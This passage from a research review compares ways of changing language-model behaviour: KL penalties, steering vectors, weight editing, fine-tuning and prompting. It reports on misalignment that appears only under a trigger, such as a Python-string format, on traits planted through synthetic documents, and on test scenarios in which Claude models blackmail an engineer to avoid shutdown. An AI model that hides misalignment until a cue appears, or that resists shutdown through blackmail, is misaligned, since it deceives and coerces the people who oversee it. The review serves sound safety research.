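*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the KL penalty has a similar drawback when a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's misalignment. Raising the penalty's weight to 5 cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the intended task fell by 12.3 points. A more selective penalty, which acts only when the model drifts too far along one direction linked to the unwanted trait, cut misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Unlike the KL penalty, it requires the engineer to know that direction in advance.

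### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Some defences may hide broad misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they instructed it in a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25%. The questions were still unrelated to programming, but the format resembled the training data.

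They found the same pattern with a set of recipes where only the fish dishes contained poison. A model trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the prompt was about someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the person was bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, the misalignment rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Inoculation prompting left larger gaps. Models inoculated with a prompt about being malicious became misaligned again under harmless prompts, including one telling them to be as truth-seeking as possible.

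This is a serious concern for interleaving as Kaczér and colleagues used it. Their mixture was about 95% bad examples, much like the one that left GPT-4o misaligned only under the Python prompt. The examples they chose to interleave might also remove the hidden misalignment, but low rates on general questions can't establish that. Dubiński and colleagues still think these defences could be useful, because the defences also reduced misalignment when the cue was present.

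### Behaviours that training has linked

The same narrow training can change two models' other behaviours by very different amounts, depending on what the models learned before. Hahm, Jin and colleagues show this in *Behavioral Couplings* (October 2026). They call two behaviours coupled if fine-tuning a model to show one also brings out the other.

They created such links on purpose. For one experiment, they wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopaedia entries, news articles and fiction, about a character called Ducky. Ducky explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained a model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style.

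The model began urging users to let their friendships lapse. A model given only the same fine-tuning never did this, and neither did one given only the documents. Hahm and colleagues tested two models on three invented characters, and the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Fine-tuning on a similar but different behaviour, such as explaining science in another character's style, produced the untrained behaviour in at most 10%.

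Steering had the same effect as fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues built a steering vector for one behaviour in each pair and added it to a model that had been trained on the documents but not trained further.

| Character | Behaviour steered | Other behaviour | Highest rate of the other behaviour | After removing its direction from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
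| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

In a model that hadn't read the documents, steering didn't bring out the other behaviour. To test whether the two behaviours simply had overlapping directions, the researchers removed from the steering vector any part that pointed along the other behaviour's vector. The other behaviour still appeared, as the last column shows. Making two steering vectors perpendicular therefore doesn't guarantee that they act independently, which fits the poor record of cosine similarity in predicting side effects.

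These are the highest rates from a search over layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only in some of those settings. The link was also unusually explicit in the documents. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. Ordinary training data rarely contains such a rule, so links that form by accident may be much weaker.

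Broad changes in behaviour may also be hard to trace. In one case, one set of documents linked the rubber-duck style to discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. No single document mentioned both the style and whisky, but fine-tuning on the style alone made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers. Training the model beforehand to avoid the unwanted behaviour prevented it, but this works only if the engineer already knows which behaviour to prevent.

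### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Training can also change too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in tests based on fictional dilemmas. Each test gives a model acting as an agent a goal and a chance to reach it by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic wanted to change the broader tendency that the tests were meant to reveal, not just stop blackmail in one kind of story.

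The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions from the training data. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

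Yet training on such cases didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. It fixed the behaviour in situations close to the test but changed little elsewhere. This can be worse than no improvement, because the test no longer detects the remaining problem.

A dataset that looked much less like the test did better. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant answers carefully, in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did best on an older version of the automated audit.

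Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than showing it the behaviour alone. Their strongest evidence is the effect of improving the answers. In the last step of building the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles more closely. The trained model misbehaved on the test 19% of the time without that step and about 1% with it. But reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the best test-like dilemmas also contained ethical reasoning and still didn't improve the audits. The change of setting, from an agent facing temptation to a user asking for advice, probably mattered as well.

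## Steering, fine-tuning and prompting compared on the same tests

Most published results for steering, editing and fine-tuning come from separate papers that measure side effects on scales that can't be converted into one another, so these results can't be used to rank the methods. Editing papers count how many neighbouring facts the edit leaves unchanged, steering papers often report perplexity on Wikipedia, and fine-tuning papers report accuracy lost on unrelated benchmarks.

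Even one method can get very different scores on the same model and dataset. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B kept its answers to unrelated CounterFact prompts 74% of the time after editing with MEMIT. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) reported 94%. Much of the gap is probably because Scialanga and colleagues applied all the MEMIT edits at once, while Cao and colleagues mainly tested single edits. Comparing MEMIT's score from one paper with another method's score from the other could therefore make either method look better.

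### Why one setting isn't enough

Researchers who run every method on the same test must still choose how strongly to apply each one. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-70B-Chat to refuse harmful requests that came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to defeat the model's refusals. They also measured its average accuracy on school maths, programming and common-sense questions.

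| Steering strength | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

Raising the steering strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increases refusals by half a point but lowers accuracy by ten points. A paper that tested only 1.5 would make steering look far more damaging than it needs to be. At 2.0, the model does worse on both measures than with no steering.

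One setting is better than another if it achieves more success with less damage. If it produces more of both, the choice depends on how much damage the developer will accept. A fair comparison therefore needs to plot success against damage across each method's whole range of settings. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in this way, but most comparisons between families of methods rely on one or two settings.

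### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran an early large comparison of steering, fine-tuning and prompting. They tried to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept's presence (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

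3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer full of bridges that ignores the request gets nothing. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five requests and tested it on five others.

Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA 0.62 and the ordinary difference-of-means steering vector 0.24. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. Training the steering vector helped a lot. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it, reached 0.54.

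Vectors from sparse autoencoders scored only 0.17, although the benchmark took its concepts from lists of autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues attributed this partly to poor automatic labels for the features. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

The ranking of families also depends on which methods are counted in each. LoReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, scored 0.74. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but later researchers count it as steering, which makes the gap between steering and prompting much smaller.

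### SteerScope and its eleven kinds of damage

AxBench measures only two side effects, relevance and fluency. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, adds nine more. It compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models and 500 concepts, at up to 14 strengths each. Success is the concept score from AxBench, from 0 to 2. The damage score combines:

- relevance and fluency
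- accuracy on MMLU, on competition maths, and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks
- obedience to precise instructions, such as a word limit
- accuracy on TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias, for questions with and without enough information to answer
- the share of jailbreak requests that succeed, and the share of harmless requests the model refuses

For each of eleven measures, Yang and colleagues take the change from the unsteered model and count it as positive if the measure got worse. They divide the change by the length of the measure's scale, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. The damage score is the average of the eleven results, weighted equally, so a score of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by a tenth of their scales on average.

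This average can hide losses. If relevance and fluency each fall by half a point and nothing else changes, the damage score is only 0.045. Improvements also cancel losses, so a method that makes a model refuse more jailbreaks can reduce its accuracy elsewhere and still look harmless. Siu and colleagues avoided this cancellation by squaring the changes before averaging them.

In the prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the instruction goes before the user's request. On both models, no activation-steering method was more successful than this baseline without also doing more composite damage. One of the best was A-PSR, which learns a steering vector for every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger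 one, with damage scores of 0.11 and 0.12.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test with 50 concepts, in which they gave the models the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and reported success and relevance separately. They kept each method at the strength that had given it the best AxBench-style overall score. The table shows results for the smaller model, with both measures scored from 0 to 2.

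| Method | Success gained, English | Success gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Full fine-tuning (SFT) | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

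Compared with prompting, LoRA raised success by a further 0.12 but lowered relevance by a further 0.19. The difference of means did worse than prompting on both measures. Full fine-tuning looks especially damaging, but its figures cover only 13 concepts, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The methods tended to do more damage in other languages than in English. Relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect, and fluency fell further for 9. The difference of means was just as successful in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much. Testing it only in English would have missed more than half of that loss.

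### How well the result holds up

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. Prompting remained undominated in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When they concentrated most of the weight in each draw on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. The result doesn't depend on equal weighting, but a developer who cares about one side effect could still find a better method than prompting.

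Calling prompting "undominated" means that no other setting had both more success and less damage. It doesn't mean that prompting is the best choice for everyone. A-PSR had more success but also more damage, so neither dominates the other. On AxBench's overall score, which counts only relevance and fluency as side effects, A-PSR gained more than prompting, with 0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger one.

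Some steering methods may also have been applied at a poor layer, because SteerScope applies every single-layer method at layer 20. In AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.18 at layer 20. The choice of layer can't explain the result for A-PSR, which acts on all layers.

The success score relies entirely on GPT-4o-mini, which also rates relevance and fluency. When Wu and colleagues checked this judge against five people, its scores correlated at 0.58 with the human ratings, and the people's ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another. So the judge is about as reliable as a person, but people don't agree very well on this task. Random errors should mostly average out over thousands of answers, but a consistent bias would not. For instance, if the judge gives higher scores to answers that mention the concept by name, and prompted models do that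 more often, the results would favour prompting.

Model size is a bigger gap in the evidence. Both models belong to one family and are small by current standards. In AxBench, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference-of-means steering stayed at 0.24. If this continued, prompting's lead would be wider on today's largest models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

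The targets probably matter most. "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to ask for in words, and these models have been trained heavily to follow instructions. Prompting has a smaller advantage when the target is hard to describe or when an attacker writes part of the prompt. The eleven damage measures cover far fewer behaviours than the 67 in Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix, so every method here may have side effects that SteerScope doesn't detect.

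### What steering still offers

Developers can turn a steering vector's strength up or down, whereas reducing a behaviour slightly through prompting means rewriting the prompt without knowing how much the behaviour will change. Steering can also have a larger effect. On the smaller model, A-PSR's gain of 1.31 was well above any prompt's.

Yang and colleagues' second prompting baseline tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the larger model, this prompt raised success by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, but it lowered relevance by 0.51, compared with only 0.20 for A-PSR. A-PSR was the better choice for a developer who needs very high success and cares mainly about relevance.

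Steering at low strength occasionally improved other abilities. Some vectors slightly raised the smaller model's MMLU score, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the steered concept and the tested ability share directions in the model, since adding or subtracting a random vector should have much the same effect.

The steering methods that use the least compute also need few examples. Difference of means kept a fairly large part of its effect with a handful of examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more. But the full effect of difference of means was small, and the simple prompt needs no examples.

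### Writing a steering vector into the weights

Steering and weight editing are similar because both add a vector to a layer's output. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, steering changes the output from Wh to Wh + αv, adding the same vector for every input. A rank-one weight change vkᵀ gives Wh + v(kᵀh), so the size of the addition depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes an activation update as a rank-one LoRA update constrained to a single direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) applies the same training method to local weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors.

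Sun and colleagues' method, also called Steer2Edit, uses this link to turn a steering vector into weight edits without any training. It treats each attention head and each feed-forward neuron as a separate component. Let v be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and μ the component's average input. The score g is the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output, Wμ. The edit is

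ΔW = λvkᵀ, with k = Wᵀv / |Wᵀv|.

Since kᵀh is proportional to vᵀWh, the edit strengthens or weakens the component's existing contribution along v and has no effect on inputs where that contribution is zero.

The size λ comes from maximising the total of gλ over all components, minus a penalty on |λ| and λ². The solution is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty and α, between 0 and 1, sets how many components stay untouched. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. Both v and k have length 1, so the penalty measures the plain size of the weight change, without weighting it by the directions that ordinary inputs use.

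On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised the share of jailbreaks refused from 49.9% to 88.2%, while ordinary steering at its strongest tested setting raised it to 80.1%. Both methods also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked risky. That share rose from 60.1% to 66.4% with Steer2Edit and to 76.0% with ordinary steering. Steer2Edit also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 35.5% to 28.0%.

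The loss of accuracy from Steer2Edit varied greatly between models. With Steer2Edit, Llama-2-70B-Chat refused 97.0% of jailbreaks, but its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 98.2%, and its accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. Steering that model to the same accuracy produced a refusal rate of 85.4%.

It isn't clear that Steer2Edit's advantage comes from editing weights, because the method also picks which components to change. With AUSteer, a steering method that picks individual units, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 77.2% of jailbreaks and had an accuracy of 30.2%. With Steer2Edit, it refused more jailbreaks but was less accurate. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of intervention from that of the choice of components. Their main comparisons also don't include a prompting baseline, so they don't show whether Steer2Edit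 beats a simple prompt.

The examples used to build the steering vector also affected how much accuracy fell on ordinary questions. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B to be more truthful, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. With the same settings but labels from a different judge model, TruthfulQA accuracy rose to 50.6% and ordinary accuracy was 66.3%. Better labels may have removed most of the side effect while slightly reducing the gain in truthfulness.

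Fine-tuning did poorly in these tests. Training the whole model on examples of refusals made it refuse harmless requests as well, and rank-one LoRA hardly changed anything. But the training sets were small and contained only positive examples, which is a hard setting for fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues also tried to change behaviour with AlphaEdit, a knowledge editor that uses a null-space constraint. Jailbreak refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%, and accuracy fell from 35.5% to 35.0%. They attribute the small effect on refusals to the constraint being too restrictive. But they also let AlphaEdit change only one layer, while Steer2Edit could change all of them, and either restriction could explain the failure. Because the edit had so little effect, the small drop in accuracy isn't evidence that AlphaEdit can change behaviour without doing damage.

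### Adding and subtracting weight changes

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes another way to get a direction in weight space. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model with LoRA on answers that show a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and another copy on answers that show its opposite. If τ₊ and τ₋ are the two changes in weights, the steered model has weights

θ + α(τ₊ − τ₋).

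Subtracting removes changes that both copies share, such as getting used to the format of the questions, and α works as an adjustable strength.

On questions unlike those used for training, activation steering had a surprisingly weak effect on flattery, while weight steering did more to change the model's answers and not just its tone. When the goal was unethical behaviour, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions and produced more answers that contradicted the model's written reasoning.

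In a third test, the researchers gave harmful questions worded like maths problems to a model trained never to refuse school maths problems. They tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of plainly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but activation steering on the same data didn't. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of maths and refusals also generalised surprisingly well, so weight steering may not always be necessary.

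These results favour weight steering for producing the intended change, but they provide little evidence about side effects, which the researchers tested only with narrow multiple-choice questions. They also tried mainly one kind of activation steering. An intervention that generalises further beyond its training data could also spread unwanted changes further. In a reader's quick replication on a small model, weight steering scored better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight activation-based methods.

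### Facts edited by steering, weights and prompts

Scialanga and colleagues, and later Cao and colleagues, tested steering and knowledge editing on the same facts. SAKE, from Scialanga and colleagues, collects activations for many paraphrases and consequences of a fact, with and without the new fact in the prompt. It then uses the same optimal-transport map as MiMiC to move the last layer's activations from the distribution without the new fact to the distribution with it. A gate applies the map only if the prompt is close enough to the edited fact. Cao and colleagues' version, MEGA, steers a range of middle and late layers instead.

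The table shows Cao and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B. The first three columns use 120 edits from CounterFact, and the last uses 120 from a different dataset about well-known people and things.

| Method | New answer given | Given on paraphrases | Unrelated answers kept | Other facts about the subject kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 45% | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| ROME | 100% | 81% | 91% | 53% |
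| MEMIT | 100% | 83% | 94% | 41% |
| New fact in the prompt | 100% | 89% | 34% | 86% |
| SAKE | 98% | 83% | 84% | 48% |
| MEGA | 99% | 91% | 89% | 33% |

In SteerScope, any steering method that was more successful than prompting also did more damage. Here, prompting was the worst at preserving unrelated answers but the best at preserving other facts about the subject. It probably did badly on unrelated answers because it puts the new fact in front of every question. Retrieval, which beat weight editing in Ren and colleagues' tests, avoids this by adding a fact only when it is relevant.

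MEGA has the highest average in Cao and colleagues' CounterFact results, 95% against MEMIT's 69%. That average includes two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact or suggests the old one. MEGA kept the new answer at least 97% of the time in both tests, while MEMIT kept it 12% of the time in one and 54% in the other. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked at most 5% of the time. Steering has a real advantage on these tests, but they account for nearly all of MEGA's lead in the average. Without them, MEGA averages 93% and MEMIT 92%.

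Scialanga and colleagues note that SAKE's protection of unrelated answers depends mainly on the gate, so here also keeping the change small contributes little. They compared the transport map with a plain mean shift behind the same gate on GPT-2 XL. The new answer carried over to 85% of paraphrases with the map and 35% with the shift. The map moves activations further than the mean shift, so the larger change worked better here, and the gate kept it from affecting other questions.

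Fairness repair is harder to compare with the other methods because it usually changes records or scores instead of a language model. Singh and colleagues provide a partial comparison in their biography experiments, where they applied a mean shift and a transport map to the same profession classifiers and measured both bias and accuracy. A fuller test would take one classifier and one parity target, then compare repairing its scores, steering its activations and fine-tuning its weights. It would need to plot accuracy, calibration and the order of people within each group against the remaining disparity, because a method can do well on one of these and badly on another.
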